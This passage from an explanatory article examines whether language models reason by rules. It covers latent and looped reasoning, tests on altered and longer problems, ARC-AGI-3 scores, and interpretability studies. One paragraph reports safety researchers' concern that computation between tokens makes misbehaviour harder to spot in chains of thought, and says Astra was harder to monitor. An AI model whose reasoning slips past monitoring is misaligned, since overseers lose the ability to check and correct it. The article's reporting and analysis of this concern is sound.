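|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 15,730 | 10,661 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 93.4 | 97.2 | 3,472 | 2,887 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 62.6 | 60.6 | 6,301 | 4,445 |
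| MBPP+ (programming) | 82.0 | 79.6 | 2,144 | 1,760 |

The saving in tokens is clearer than the effect on accuracy. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gain there is just one more problem solved, and two other models scored lower or the same. A second version, trained on 69,000 examples, reached 80% on AIME with a third fewer tokens than the untrained model that used only words. Those examples also contained shortened written solutions from a stronger model, which could have raised the score on their own.

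The system also does far less of its work in hidden states than its name suggests. When the researchers fixed the number of silent steps in advance, 50 to 60 worked best, but the model still wrote more than 10,000 tokens afterward and was less accurate than with words alone. Longer silent phases lowered accuracy further. Fifty steps can hardly have replaced the 5,000 tokens that the model no longer wrote. More likely, they changed how the written part began. A control with 50 filler tokens would show whether the content of the silent steps matters for that change.

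### Running the same layers again

A model with recurrent depth does more computation before each token but still produces tokens. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka describes several such models in an article from September 2026. Nanbeige4.2-3B sends the text through its 22 layers, then sends the resulting hidden states through the same layers again before it produces a token. This gives it 44 layers of computation with the parameters of 22. Ouro, from ByteDance, runs its 48 layers four times, for 192 layers of computation.

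Looping also sends a result that forms near the top of the layer stack back to the bottom without writing it out as a token. This can happen only as many times as the model loops, and then it has to pick a token.

Looping saves memory, but running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different ones. Raschka cites SMELT, a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary models with the same computation per token and about the same number of parameters. The looped models needed an estimated 7% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. In a 2025 study, looping improved performance on multi-step mathematics without increasing how many facts a model of a given size could memorise.

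The number of loops can also vary after training. A 3.5-billion-parameter model from 2025 has two initial layers, four that repeat in a loop, and two final ones. With 32 loops, each token passes through 132 layers. Its developers varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could choose the number later. On HellaSwag, scores levelled off after about eight loops. On GSM8K and programming problems, they kept improving with more. Unlike Coconut's training, this model's did not involve gradually removing written reasoning steps.

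So loops help with broadly the same tasks as written steps, as one would expect if much of the benefit of written steps comes from serial depth. This does not show that loops can replace written steps. All of these models can still write a chain of thought, and Raschka describes no comparison, at equal total computation, between a looped model that answers immediately and an ordinary model that writes out its steps.

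### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. Hashim writes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) that the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the computational depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

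Pachocki did not deny looping. Raschka points out that the statement would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers, but still thinks looping is highly likely. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited how far it used looping, which comes close to confirming that Astra loops its layers. Kahn adds that Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later.

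A doubling of depth is far too small to let Astra reason in hidden states instead of words, although some coverage took the report to mean that it does. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's number of layers, so this comparison uses the 32-layer model from earlier, which needed 100 written tokens to reach 3,232 successive rounds of computation. A model twice as deep would still need about 50 tokens, and without any it would have only 64 rounds. Loops might therefore shorten the chains that a model needs, but a long calculation would still depend on writing.

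Astra remains a reasoning model, according to Raschka, although OpenAI mostly hides its chains of thought from users, as it has since o1. Astra writes fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol at the same accuracy. Loops could contribute to this, but so could better training, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has less to correct. Safety researchers worry that more computation between tokens will make misbehaviour harder to spot in a model's chain of thought, and OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in some tests, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

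Coconut and a looped Astra differ in what passes from one position to the next. Coconut's next input is a full hidden state. A looped model that otherwise works like an ordinary transformer starts each new position from the token it has just chosen, and has access to earlier positions only through attention. Raschka describes one intermediate design from August 2026, the full-bandwidth transformer, which feeds the previous hidden state into the next pass together with the chosen token. In a billion-parameter model, this shortened the written reasoning on competition problems without reducing accuracy, but the shortening disappeared after the model was trained to follow instructions.

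## Checking whether the reasoning follows rules on unfamiliar problems

Written steps, continuous thoughts and looped layers can all lead to correct answers on problems that resemble the training data, but that alone does not make them symbolic reasoning. A model that applies rules by their form should also be able to apply them to unfamiliar problems. Researchers test this by taking a problem the model can solve, changing something irrelevant to the rule or making the problem longer, and checking whether the model still succeeds.

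### One problem and three altered versions

| Version | Problem | Answer | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? | 190 | |
| New names and numbers | Mei picks 37 lemons on Friday, 61 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. | 172 | The model remembered the original problem |
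| Irrelevant clause | As the original, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. | 190 | The model turns phrases into operations without checking whether they matter |
| Extra step | As the original, but on Monday he picks half of Saturday's number. | 219 | The model learned solutions of a certain length, or its small errors add up |

One failure is little evidence that a model doesn't follow rules, since people who know how to multiply still make slips, and a neural network can too. If a model does follow rules, its slips should become steadily more common as a problem gets longer, but they should not depend on whether the names in the problem are familiar. Success can also be misleading, because the model may have trained on many problems altered in the same way.

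### School problems with new numbers and useless facts

For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, which saw eight worked examples and wrote out their steps. The harder versions had extra clauses, such as a second price drop and a discount on large bills in a question about the price of a phone call.

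| Accuracy (%) | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most models did better on the original questions than on versions with new names and numbers, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the originals had leaked into the training data. But with only 100 original questions, a model with a true accuracy of 90% would often score anywhere between 84% and 96%. The models also all answered the same questions, so if these happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, nearly all the models would have scored higher on them. Mirzadeh and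 colleagues found the drop statistically significant for most of the models they checked, but concede that it is not significant under the assumptions of a critique by Ivanova and colleagues.

That objection does not explain the effect of irrelevant clauses, which lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points and o1-preview's by 15. On the kiwi problem, o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Some of the other questions are less clear. One asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and o1-preview left out the donated items. A person might do the same, since school problems rarely include useless information. The researchers did not report how people did on these questions, so it is hard to say how much of the drop reflects bad reasoning. But this convention can't be the whole explanation, because some models did no better after seeing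 eight solved versions of the same problem without the useless clause, which should have made clear what to ignore.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Even in 2024, added clauses hurt the smaller models badly but had almost no effect on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. No one seems to have published results for 2026 models on these questions.

### New combinations of familiar operations

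Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so they cannot be sure which problems are new to it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using models trained from scratch on two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. In the main test, the model had to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate string before the answer.

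The models got 100% of answers right on pairs of operations from the training data. When they had trained on three of the four possible pairs, they got 0.01% of answers right on the fourth, even though their intermediate strings were always correct. For example, a model that had to replace the letters of ABCD twice would correctly write NOPQ, but then move the first letter to the end and answer OPQN instead of ABCD. Models trained only to replace the letters and then move the first one got every answer right when the order was reversed, because both orders give the same result, but their intermediate strings were always wrong.

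Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and sometimes added or removed letters to match the training length.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, and support this with a theorem:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

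$R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error on test problems, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on $n$ training examples, and $B$ is the largest possible error on a single problem. $\Delta$ measures how much the two sets of problems differ, from 0 to 1, and the inequality holds with probability $1-\delta$. The inequality guarantees a low test error when a model does well in training and the test problems are similar, but it does not imply a high error when the problems differ. For a pair of operations that never occurred in training, $\Delta$ is 1, so the right side exceeds $B$ and the inequality holds whatever the test error is.

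The experiment is better evidence than the theorem, but it gave the models little reason to learn a general rule. When the test was to replace the letters twice, every training problem that began with a replacement had a move next, so a model could learn to always move after replacing, without reading the second instruction. The models also recovered quickly when the missing kind of problem made up about 0.015% of some additional training data. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that performance depends on having similar training examples. But the fast recovery also suggests that the models had already learned the separate operations and only needed to learn that these could be combined in a new way.

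Model size does not seem to explain the failures. The models trained from scratch had up to 3 billion parameters, and two pretrained models with 8 and 14 billion showed similar trends after further training on the letter tasks. However, this narrow training could have taught the pretrained models the same shortcut.

### Puzzles of increasing size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), also from Apple, tested models on four puzzles, making each puzzle larger while keeping its rules the same. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. A program checked every move. The study compared reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude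 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, with versions that did not write long chains of thought.

On small puzzles, the versions without long chains of thought did as well or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both kinds scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that size they also wrote shorter chains, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help.

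Critics soon argued that the experiment itself had caused these failures. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote, objects that the answers were too long for the models' output limits. At about ten tokens per move, the 64,000 tokens available are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Yet the models failed at eight disks, whose solution takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this gap and suggests that models end their answers before reaching the limit. One model did write that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. But Shojaee and colleagues reply in a revised version of their paper that, with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Stopping early would not explain an error in the moves already written.

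An accumulation of small errors is a better explanation, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each move right, it would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. That would look like a sudden collapse, even though the model was equally reliable on every move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea using ten disks with randomly ordered labels, so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy fell as the model had to write more moves, and the decline fitted a formula for accumulating errors.

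Shojaee and colleagues reject one version of this explanation, that the errors come from sampling tokens at random. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always chose the most probable token, at eight disks instead of nine. This doesn't rule out errors in the model's own computation. But a constant error rate doesn't easily explain two of their other results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed within 50 moves with twelve. It also failed at River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes only 11 moves. Each of those moves requires more searching than a move in the Tower of Hanoi, and Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing solutions are also rarer in the training data.

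Lawsen's most damaging objection concerned the River Crossing puzzle. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, but the original study counted the models' answers to these versions as failures. The revised version of the study leaves them out. The main result still holds because models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were too few trials to estimate the success rate precisely. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are well known and probably in the training data, and that using tools shows little about a model's own reasoning. Reciting a textbook program is indeed weak evidence of reasoning, but the result shows that a model can fail to carry out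 a procedure it can state correctly. This would also explain why including the algorithm in the prompt did not help, since the models may have known what to do and still made mistakes doing it.

### Exact work with and without code in 2026

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tests out-of-distribution (OOD) reasoning with randomly generated puzzles, so that models cannot rely on memorised programs. Each puzzle hides a formula that turns a string of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. Each term in the formula has its own switch and three of 12 data bits, and it counts if the switch and all three bits are 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms count.

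The model receives the terms found so far and 32 new examples in which the next term is switched on. It must work out the effect of the known terms, cancel it, and find the three bits that explain what is left. There are 220 possible triples, so a random guess succeeds about 0.5% of the time. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort, with and without a code-execution tool.

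| Known terms | Sol, no code | Sol, code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

With 15 known terms, Sol got every puzzle right without code, so it could find and follow the procedure, but it could not carry it out at a much larger scale. Koplow and colleagues call the number of terms compositional depth. This differs from serial depth because the model already has the earlier terms and can evaluate them in any order. It then only has to determine whether an odd number of them count, much as counting the swaps is enough to solve the problem of the two cups. The larger puzzles mainly require more work to be done without mistakes. With 127 terms and 32 examples, a model that checks every term against every example must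 make 4,064 small evaluations, and even a low error rate could ruin the answer.

Another experiment separated writing the code from running it. Two smaller Qwen3 reasoning models solved a step with 31 known terms by running code. The researchers then left the working program and its output in the context, turned off the tool, and asked for the next step. Neither model got more than 0.4% right, even after three chances to revise its answer, so a correct program was of almost no use to these models without a tool to run it.

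### Learning unfamiliar games

Unlike Koplow's puzzles, which tell the model what to do, ARC-AGI-3 gives the player no instructions. It is a set of turn-based games on a two-dimensional grid, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things out. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number people needed. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and listed 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

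The two models were tested with different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes its moves back. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record got too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives Astra's scores under both arrangements in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

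| Score on ARC-AGI-3 (%) | ARC Prize's standard harness | Reasoning kept, old material summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 (public games only) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |

The fairest comparison is therefore between 7.8% and 62.7%, still a very large improvement. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported a score of only 0.43% for GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, considers it acceptable for companies to use different settings if they report them and the cost.

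With the more generous harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels. Astra probably had not memorized the test games, because ARC Prize does not publish them, but it may have trained on similar ones. ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

Astra also kept notes in its own symbolic shorthand, with very little English. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and others record plans such as extending one part of a mechanism and then retracting another. Marcus, who has long argued for combining neural networks with symbols, sees the notes as vindication in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but says that nobody knows how robust the ability is. The notes show that Astra can describe a game in symbols, but they don't show that its moves depend on the description.

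### What a high score leaves open

A high score on unfamiliar problems makes memorisation less likely, but does not show how the model reached its answers. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible sources of high accuracy: real reasoning ability, exposure to similar training data, and a larger compute budget. Even if the reasoning is real, it could take place in written steps, in hidden states or in a program the model runs.

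Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate the difficulty. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the more generous harness and 35.2% in the standard one. But a game lasts for many turns, and Astra could still write notes and read them back, so these scores don't show that hidden computation was enough. Much of the 61-point difference between the harnesses probably comes from a better record of earlier play rather than from preserved reasoning, since there should have been little reasoning to preserve at that setting.

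Running code is easier to rule out as an explanation for the 99.9% result, because that result does not come from the setup in which Astra could run programs. In that setup, according to ARC Prize, Astra built maze solvers and search tools for individual games.

A more informative experiment would give one model the same new problems under four conditions: an immediate answer, written steps without code, filler tokens of the same length as those steps, and code. It would then repeat the test on altered and longer versions of each problem and measure how much accuracy drops in each condition. If immediate answers stayed accurate, the model would be applying the rule in its hidden states. If answers stayed accurate only with written steps, the model would need the steps to apply the rule. If answers to long problems stayed accurate only with code, the model could express the rule in code but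 not reliably carry it out itself. Koplow and colleagues come closest to this design, but they did not test immediate answers or filler.

The games need a different control because every move leaves a record. An experimenter could change one rule in Astra's notes and remove its earlier reasoning, while leaving the game unchanged. If Astra's next moves followed the altered rule, the notes would be guiding its play.

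## Looking inside the model for separate machinery

A model can reach a right answer by applying a rule or by another method that gives the same results, and its behaviour may not show which it used. Researchers with access to the model's parameters can look for the components that produce the answer and interfere with them. They can also check this way whether written reasoning depends on separate components.

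### Reading, changing and steering

The easiest method is to read information out of hidden states. Researchers record the states while a model works through many problems, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from them, such as the last digit of a sum. The logit lens also reads hidden states, but needs no training. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe could probably tell whether a model was asked to add 36 and 59 in English or French, which doesn't affect the sum. A powerful probe might even predict 95 from states that contain only 36 and 59, by learning to add them itself.

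Researchers test which components a model uses by changing them and seeing what happens to the answer. They can ablate a component, which means disabling it, for instance by setting its output to zero, or patch it, which means replacing its output with what it produced on a different problem. Patching gives better evidence because researchers can predict a particular new answer. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the representation of Texas inside Claude with that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce.

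Steering switches a behaviour on by adding a direction, which is a list of numbers $v$, to a hidden state $h$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. One way to find $v$ is to average the hidden states over cases that show the behaviour and subtract the average over cases that don't. Steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so if it makes a model check its work, those parameters must already have allowed checking. The model may still never check its work without steering.

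### Symbols in the hidden states

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for symbol processing in an open Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it sequences in which the third word repeats either the first (A-B-A) or the second (A-B-B). Marcus and colleagues used these patterns in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. The words are arbitrary, so knowing which words usually occur together does not help complete the pattern. After two complete examples, the model finished a third correctly 95% of the time without writing out any intermediate steps.

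Suppose the prompt contains *lamp river lamp*, *stone piano stone* and *glove tiger*, so the next word should be *glove*. Three groups of attention heads do most of the work:

| Layers | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Symbol abstraction heads | At the second *lamp*, they attend to the first *lamp* and copy its place in the example instead of the word. This marks the item as "same as the first", or A. They do the same for *stone*. |
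| Middle | Symbolic induction heads | After *tiger*, they attend to the last item of each complete example, where they find A, and predict that A comes next. |
| Late | Retrieval heads | They attend to the item that plays the role of A in the unfinished example, and copy the word *glove*. |

To test whether the early and middle heads carry roles or words, the researchers used pairs of prompts with different rules but the same answer. One prompt might contain *lamp river lamp* and end in *glove tiger*, while the other contains *river lamp lamp* and ends in *tiger glove*, so the answer to both is *glove*. The researchers replaced the outputs of heads in the first prompt with their outputs from the second. If the heads carried only the word, the answer would still be *glove*. If they carried the role "same as the second", the answer should shift towards *tiger*, which is wrong in both original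 prompts. It did shift that way for the heads they identified. Disabling the most influential heads also quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero, while disabling the least influential ones had little effect until almost none were left.

These variables are only approximately abstract. A variable in a computer program works the same way whatever value it holds, but the outputs of the early and middle heads kept some trace of the particular word. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why models reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logical form is the same. The middle heads are also largely the same ones that earlier research had linked to representing whatever task the examples in a prompt illustrate, so they are probably not used only for symbols.

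Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of pattern. Their transformers also developed symbol abstraction heads but applied the rule differently. They stored the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of the hidden state, then rearranged them according to the rule so that the right one reached the output. Two transformers can therefore solve the same puzzle by different mechanisms.

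To measure how much a network relied on roles, Li and Webb took the hidden state at the third word, subtracted the average state for one role and added the average for the other. The flip rate was the share of answers that then switched to the other rule, and it depended mostly on how varied the training data was. With a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules, the networks solved new problems but had a flip rate of only 5%. With ten rules, the flip rate was 95%. When each word always played the same role in training, the flip rate was close to zero, though the networks still did well on ordinary test problems. Networks with a small vocabulary failed when the researchers reversed the roles. These results may help explain why Zhao and colleagues' letter-shifting models, which had trained on three of four combinations of operations, learned a shortcut instead of a rule.

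The network's design mattered much less. When Li and Webb removed transformer features that seemed useful for processing symbols, flip rates stayed at about 90% or higher. Even plain feed-forward networks without attention showed the same signs of symbolic processing.

### Adding numbers by two routes

Claude's mental arithmetic looks less like a program. Anthropic's researchers found two paths for 36 + 59, one that estimates the sum and one that computes its last digit. Neither is enough alone, but if the estimate narrows the sum to somewhere between 90 and 99, a last digit of 5 leaves only 95. The last-digit path resembles a rule for symbols, since numbers ending in 6 and 9 always have a sum ending in 5, but the estimate does not because it only has to be close. Other models may use more discrete representations. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes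 work by Chen and colleagues that found representations resembling discrete states during multi-digit arithmetic.

Claude answered first and only then said that it had carried the 1, so the mismatch is not evidence about steps written before an answer. If Claude had first written that 6 + 9 is 15 and that it would carry the 1, the later tokens could have depended on those figures.

A model may thus add one way when it answers immediately and another way when it writes out the steps. The two methods may still share machinery, because each line of the written method, such as 6 + 9 = 15, is a small sum that the model has to do without further steps, perhaps by the same two paths.

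### Whether training adds reasoning or brings it out

Reinforcement learning might build new machinery for written reasoning, or it might teach a model to make better use of what it already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, approached the question by giving base models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is

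$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An invented example with two problems shows how the number of attempts can reverse a comparison:

| Invented results | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average score with 1 attempt | 6% | 45% |
| Average score with 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

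Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the chains for 25 school problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and found at least one correct chain for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find good solutions more often but leaves its reasoning within the limits of the base model. Distillation, which trains a model on the chains of a stronger one, did extend those limits.

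How convincing this is depends on what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost any chain of tokens some tiny probability, so strictly speaking a base model could write nearly any solution. But if it gets each step of a ten-step problem right 30% of the time, it would solve the whole problem only about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raised the success rate to 90% per step, the model would solve it 35% of the time. Training would then have made the problem solvable in practice, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training on solvable subtasks produces complex solutions that the base model lacked.

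*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) challenges the evidence more directly. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program assigns by checking the answer.) Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. The total number of solvable problems still fell because the model lost more problems that it could solve before. When the researchers trained only on the hardest problems, the score at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training may therefore add new abilities even when the total falls. However, the base model may already have been able to solve some of the problems it failed, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

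Steering tests more directly whether the base model already has the machinery. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted reasoning models' sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they found a direction that pushes the base model towards that behaviour. The base model then wrote the solution while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's hidden state determined which direction to add.

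| Accuracy (%) | Base model | Base model with steering | Reasoning model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School problems, 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 51.9 | 68.1 | 74.7 | 71% |
| School problems, 32B, reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% |
| School problems, 32B, distillation | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32% |
| Competition problems, 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
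| Competition problems, 32B, reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Competition problems, 32B, distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

Across all the models and benchmarks, steering closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled ones. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, it affected only 5% to 12% of the tokens. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, while distillation teaches new methods, though they acknowledge that steering may be worse at capturing what distillation changes. Their conclusion agrees with what Yue and colleagues found by counting solved problems.

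The steered model also gets more help than the title suggests. The reasoning model reads every token and signals wherever it would have written something else, often pointing out a mistake. Adding a randomly chosen category's direction at those points still closed 20% to 28% of the gap in the two pairs of models tested. The right category raised this to about 77%, while random directions made the model worse, so the choice of direction matters. Some of the gap may also have little to do with reasoning. On school problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored slightly lower than the 7-billion one, which suggests it had trouble with the format.

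The result is weaker on harder problems. For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, steering closed only 49% to 60% of the gap on competition mathematics. The rest of the gap could come from new machinery, more precise timing of existing behaviours, or behaviour that a dozen steering directions cannot express.

Other studies of the hidden states disagree about whether training creates anything new. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. The paper interprets these features as new, though they may have started out too weak to detect. It also reports that other reasoning features already existed in the base model and only became stronger. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the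 model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Most of this evidence suggests that written reasoning draws heavily on what a model learned before reinforcement learning. But the model could already have developed separate components for reasoning by then. A base model is trained on many worked solutions, and it might have learned to continue them with components that it does not use for immediate answers. Testing this requires looking for a dissociation between written reasoning and immediate answers, where disabling certain components impairs one much more than the other.

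### Removing language to see whether reasoning survives

Researchers have mainly looked for a dissociation between language and reasoning. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes formal competence, which is getting the language right, from functional competence, which is using language to do things in the world. Writing "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" and not "is asleep" takes formal competence. Functional competence requires logic, knowledge and an understanding of other people. Someone who says "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" needs both. The two rely on different brain areas in people, and Mahowald and colleagues proposed that models might also need separate mechanisms, whether designers built them in or training produced them. They judged the models of that time to be fluent but inconsistent at reasoning.

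AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a test from neuroscience. They showed each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, picked out the 1% of units (single numbers in the hidden states) that responded most strongly to the sentences, and set those units to zero. The models then continued "The quick brown fox" with strings such as "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Models that had lost the same number of random units still wrote about jumping over a lazy dog. The same approach found units specialised for reasoning in only three of the ten models tested.

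Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object that the damage may not be specific to language. Units are rarely at zero in normal use, so zeroing them puts the network in a state it has never been in. A few units also have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and selecting units by differences in activity is likely to pick them. Storing these values less precisely can be enough to ruin a model. AlKhamissi and colleagues also measured the damage with tests of language, and lower scores on these do not show that reasoning survived.

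If an ablation harms both language and reasoning, the two might share machinery. But the ablation might instead have damaged the whole network, or the model might fail reasoning tests because it can no longer understand the question or write a readable answer. To separate these possibilities, researchers could use problems written in digits with one-token answers, which need little grammar, and compare the effect with that of equally large changes to other units. They could also check whether intermediate results still form in the hidden states. If they do, the model is failing to express the answer.

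Hanna and colleagues used less disruptive methods on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each of ten tasks, they looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task when everything outside it receives input from a different problem. Circuits for different grammar tasks overlapped little, though they should overlap heavily if formal competence had its own machinery. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. But a circuit for one formal task did other formal tasks better than functional ones, which suggests some division.

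A clearer division appears in larger models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. For each task, they found the most important 0.1% of feed-forward neurons, then replaced their values with those from a slightly different problem, such as 86 + 16 instead of 86 + 15.

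| Neurons disabled | Drop in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Drop on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The effect runs in both directions, so reasoning can't simply be more fragile than language. Swapping values could still miss a language neuron that reasoning needs, because the neuron probably behaves the same way for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and the swap would then change nothing. But Han and colleagues got similar results when they set the neurons to zero or to their average value. Zeroing tends to do too much damage, so it is good evidence when it leaves reasoning almost intact. However, the language tasks mostly tested grammar and word forms, so the neurons behind them may have little to do with understanding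 what a sentence means.

Arithmetic written in words used the same neurons as arithmetic written in digits. "One hundred thirty-two minus one hundred twenty-nine" and "132 − 129" therefore seem to lead to much the same computation. This is evidence against separate verbal and symbolic machinery, at least for short arithmetic problems.

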